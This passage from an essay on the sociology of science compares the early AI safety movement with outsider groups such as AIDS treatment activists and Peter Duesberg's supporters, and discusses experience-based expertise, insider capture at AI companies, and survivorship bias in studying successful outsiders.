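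The activists also had direct experience of the subject. They or their friends were taking the drugs, and they knew what it was like to be in a trial. Amateur astronomers have likewise seen the stars they report on. The founders of AI safety had no such experience and had to rely on argument. Collins and colleagues think scientists should usually take responsibility for learning what experienced outsiders know, rather than expect the outsiders to become scientists. That would have worked well for the Cumbrian sheep farmers, but it is less useful advice for AI safety. A machine learning researcher who followed it in 2005 would have learned the Singularity Institute's arguments, which might have been worth knowing, but would not have gained any knowledge that came from experience.

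The activists' split has a counterpart in AI safety. People who work at AI companies know things about the newest models that outsiders can't, and some outsiders think these insiders have adopted their employers' outlook, as the dispute over Anthropic in November 2026 showed. Critics of the companies' safety researchers have a more obvious reason to worry than the activists' critics had, because the researchers work for the AI companies, whereas the activists on government committees did not work for the drug companies whose products they were judging.

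### The outsiders nobody studies

People who write about outsiders in science mostly choose the ones who succeeded. Collins and colleagues think celebrated cases like the AIDS activists are probably rare, and warn against treating them as typical.

Studying only the outsiders who influenced a science can overstate how much it helps to learn the science's language. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 groups of outsiders try to influence a science and 65 of them learn its language. Five groups succeed, all of them from among the 65. Someone who studies only those five will miss the 60 groups that learned the language and failed. Learning the language may well be necessary, but it raised a group's chance of success only from zero to about 8%.

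The AIDS epidemic also provides an example of lay activism that failed. Peter Duesberg, a well-known virologist at Berkeley, argued that HIV does not cause AIDS. Some activists and journalists supported him, and their publicity helped get his arguments into major scientific journals. Epstein found that laypeople had far less influence on this question than on drug trials, and suggests that research on causes is more closed to outsiders. Another reason is that Duesberg was wrong, and the evidence against him kept growing. His supporters lived through the same epidemic as Harrington, and some of them could also critique a scientific paper. A comparison that cites only the activists who improved the trials leaves these supporters out.

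Critics can make the same mistake in reverse by citing parapsychology. Its failure doesn't show that AI safety is mistaken, just as the success of the AIDS activists doesn't show that it is right. Estimating an outsider's chances fairly would require a list of outsider groups made before anyone knew whether they would succeed, and few such lists exist. Yudkowsky was not the only self-taught person with ambitious ideas about AI in 2000, but the others are hard to find now because few people had any reason to keep what they wrote.
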